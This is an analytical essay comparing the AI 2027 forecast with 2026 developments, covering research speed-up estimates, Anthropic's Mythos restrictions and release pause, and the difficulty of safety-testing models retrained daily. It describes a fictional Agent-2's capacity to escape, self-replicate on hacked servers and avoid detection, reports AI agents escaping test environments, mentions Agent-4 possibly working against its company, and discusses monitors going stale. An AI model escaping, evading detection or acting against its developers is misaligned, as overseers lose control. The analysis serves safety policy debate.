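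The best sceptical reply accounts for those unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. Not all of the jump should count as AI speeding up research, because a bigger model comes at least partly from more computing power. But if the true acceleration is 1.63x and AI's share is still 80%, the multiplier is about 2, the same as the latest Agent-1's, which would put reality roughly on schedule.

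The half-and-half split is also questionable. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If a lab's progress depends on growing computing power to reveal the value of such algorithms, faster researchers can't speed up all of the "algorithmic" half. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this reduces the speedup but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the measurement much.

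The index is becoming less reliable at the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A benchmark made of well-specified tasks also misses most of what a scientist does.

### How good is AI's research taste?

A LessWrong commenter objected that Agent-2 is a jump rather than an extrapolation. The scenario had broadly matched the commenter's expectations until January 2027, but they predicted that a system trained the way OpenBrain trains Agent-2 wouldn't have Agent-2's abilities. They didn't rule out that labs might be on course to automate research some other way.

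The objection is partly right, since nobody derived the 3x from a trend. For engineering, though, the jump now looks small, from perhaps 2.4x in the autumn to 3x in January. The objection remains reasonable for research taste, because there is much less evidence about it.

Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's research taste indirectly, by keeping only the simulated futures from their forecasting model that matched METR's speed-up. In the median case, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, well above Agent-2's 25th percentile. This estimate is derived from METR's speed-up, so if METR's figure is too high, this one probably is too.

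Taste may also be harder to train than engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training it with exercises such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs from the six months after the model's training data ends, but they admit that reliable answers are hard to get. They also give a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers needs new science, not just more engineering.

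AIs should acquire some parts of research taste sooner than others. When a model predicts the result of a short experiment, the lab soon finds out whether it was right, so reinforcement learning can reward correct predictions. It takes longer to find out whether a model chose the right proposal or noticed the result that matters. An AI could therefore plan the next experiment better than anyone at OpenBrain and still choose worse projects than a new hire. The "25th percentile" figure combines both skills, and nobody has measured it.

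## Why the lab keeps Agent-2 from the public

OpenBrain could sell Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research, but it keeps the model to itself. The official reason is its safety team's finding that if Agent-2 escaped from the company and "wanted" to survive, it might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use the servers as a base for pursuing any other goals. The team doesn't know how well this would work over several weeks. It tested only whether Agent-2 could do these things, and has no evidence that Agent-2 would try.

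The AI Futures Project puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when it writes that OpenBrain decides against a release. The company also wants to concentrate on its own AI research. Post-training is still improving Agent-2 a lot, so there is little reason to turn it into a product yet. Labs also often take a few months to release a model, partly for red-teaming, or trying to make the model misbehave before the public can use it. OpenBrain might well have kept Agent-2 private in January even if the safety team had found nothing.

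The official reason also addresses only part of the danger. Keeping Agent-2 private stops criminals from using it, but the copies that might escape are in OpenBrain's own datacentres, where thousands of them will soon be doing research. AI safety researchers had worried for years that a lab would use a model internally to speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. A footnote in AI 2027 describes OpenBrain reversing this argument by citing the model's research ability as a reason to tell the public less. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said of real models in November 2026, making the same point as the safety researchers.

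### Who knows

About 250 people are supposed to know everything Agent-2 can do. Of the 200 at OpenBrain, 140 work on making models more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on assessing dangerous capabilities and 10 on alignment (giving models the goals their developers intend). The other 10 are executives. The 50 government officials include 15 from the White House and 10 each from the defence and energy departments.

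Several Chinese spies also know about Agent-2. Many are staff whom China has coerced, for instance through family members there. The secrecy therefore hides Agent-2 from American voters better than from OpenBrain's main foreign rival, which steals the model in February.

A circle of 200 is small for a company that had about 3,000 staff a year earlier. Presumably many people outside it use Agent-2 without having seen the escape results. That arrangement seems hard to keep up, though in the scenario OpenBrain still hasn't released Agent-2 in May.

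### What happened with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This was 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview.

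Like OpenBrain in the forecast, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do, and its own staff used it first. The worrying skill was also similar. Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws and a less clear gain in finding them, so Anthropic's stated reason had some basis.

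But the public knew about Mythos within six weeks, and outsiders were using it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence officials, who value it as a weapon, but doesn't tell the companies whose software it could break into. The delay before Mythos's general launch was also close to the few months that AI 2027 treats as normal.

By the autumn, the labs were holding back more. In February, a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post guessed that the labs had the best coding models only about a month before customers did. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones at all. AI agents also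 escaped test environments during the year, a much smaller feat than surviving for weeks on hacked servers.

The labs publicized what these models could do. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, that was found with an unreleased research version of Claude. Companies that need customers and investors have good reason to show off a model they aren't selling. AI 2027 was roughly right about the private models, but so far it looks wrong in predicting that labs would keep quiet about them.

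### Anthropic's pause and its 14-day wait

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, and is moving more than 100 additional staff from building models to safety and security work.

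The pause on releases puts Anthropic in much the same position as OpenBrain, with models that its staff can use and its customers can't. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that another of Amodei's measures makes Anthropic wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. OpenBrain saves Agent-2 for that same research. From day 15, however, Anthropic may do as OpenBrain does and use a model it still doesn't sell for capabilities research.

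*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow AI progress. The six-week training delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, because research and most of the progress continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

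In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that waiting 14 days before using each new AI model in research would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures aren't precise to the day, since the AI Futures Project had badly underestimated the speed-up of 2026 only months earlier. But it makes sense that keeping each new AI model out of research for a time would matter more than postponing one training run.

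The training delay would hardly affect the January forecast, because Agent-2 is already past pretraining. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes suspected that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend its computing power on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that after such a public promise, someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Both could be right, because Anthropic could pause pretraining as promised and still spend January improving a model it already has.

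In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

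In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that this longer wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

### Can a lab afford to hold back?

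AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead among top US companies was about zero to two months. One reader doubted that anyone was in the lead, because different companies were ahead at different things.

A lab loses more business by keeping a model off the market when its lead is short. OpenBrain loses little by hiding Agent-2 because it has just released a cheap version of Agent-1 that beats everything else on sale. If its lead were only two months, a rival would have an equally good product by March. Fortune (2026) described real labs weighing the same risk of losing customers to a more capable competitor. Holding back also protects the public much less once a rival releases something just as dangerous.

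Still, Anthropic took 15 weeks to bring a Mythos-class model to general users, which is longer than the lead that Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated. In the meantime, it could keep selling its older models, and its researchers could use the new one. When Amodei announced the November measures, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that the measures didn't make investors panic.

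Waiting before using a model internally is harder to justify in a race, because it gives up research speed as well as sales. A six-week wait would use up most of a two-month lead, but only a sixth to a half of OpenBrain's lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

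Competition therefore pushes a lab both towards and away from OpenBrain's choice to keep Agent-2 from the public. The lab has to sell something, but it has even more reason to let its researchers use its best model. The AI Futures Project relies on this competitive pressure later in the story. In the autumn of 2027, the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 because it may be working against the company, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because China is two months behind.

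### Testing a model that changes every day

Daily retraining makes any decision about safety harder, because a test covers only the version tested. Suppose the safety team starts a three-week examination of Agent-2 on 4 January. By the time it reports on 25 January, OpenBrain will have updated the weights 21 times, and nobody at the company will be using the version the team examined.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that safety testing wrongly treats AI systems as finished objects. Learning can weaken a system's refusals, or improve a dangerous skill as a by-product of a useful one. For example, a coding assistant that helps a security researcher might become better at breaking into software. Similarly, in AI 2027, the training that teaches Agent-1 to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker.

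Side effects can be much stranger. In one case that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. That is harmless, but a safety team probably wouldn't have predicted it. Safety monitors can also go out of date. A monitor tuned to spot bad reasoning in one version of a model may raise false alarms about the next version or miss a new kind of failure.

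Ideally, a lab would repeat its tests after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. Their argument applies only partly to Agent-2, because their paper is mainly about AI that adapts by itself after release, and it sets aside new versions issued by a developer. OpenBrain has only one master version to check, so it could run a quick set of automatic tests every night. But it couldn't repeat slower tests that often, such as having experts spend weeks looking for an unexpected weakness.

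They suggest two ways to cope. One is to put copies of a system through many possible sequences of experience in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and see what they turn into. OpenBrain could train a spare copy of Agent-2 a week ahead of the main one and examine it. But the spare copy would have to generate its own training data, which would cost roughly as much as the real training.

The other suggestion is to forecast where a system's behaviour is heading. Daily updates help here, because they give the safety team a long series of results. If Agent-2 passed an escape test 2% of the time on 1 January and 4% on 15 January, the team could expect about 8% by the end of the month and tighten security before then. (These numbers are invented.) The method would fail if the rate jumped suddenly, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that some systems may be fundamentally hard to forecast.

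Amodei's 14-day wait has the same problem. It starts "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", but Agent-2 never finishes training. If every daily version counts, OpenBrain's researchers will always be using one that is two weeks old. If only big advances count, the wait may never start, because each day's update may be too small, even though a month of updates adds up to a much stronger model. In his estimate for the longer wait that Amodei wants required by law, Lifland "generously" assumes that every small improvement counts.

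A public release is easier to make safe than internal use. OpenBrain could freeze one day's version, test it for as long as necessary and sell that. Its own researchers will want the latest version, which nobody has had time to test properly. The company could make them use a tested version from three weeks earlier, and by Gould and Bostock's reasoning this wouldn't slow them much at first. It would slow them more as research sped up. Agent-2 doubles the overall pace of progress, so a three-week-old model is already as far behind as a six-week-old one used to be.
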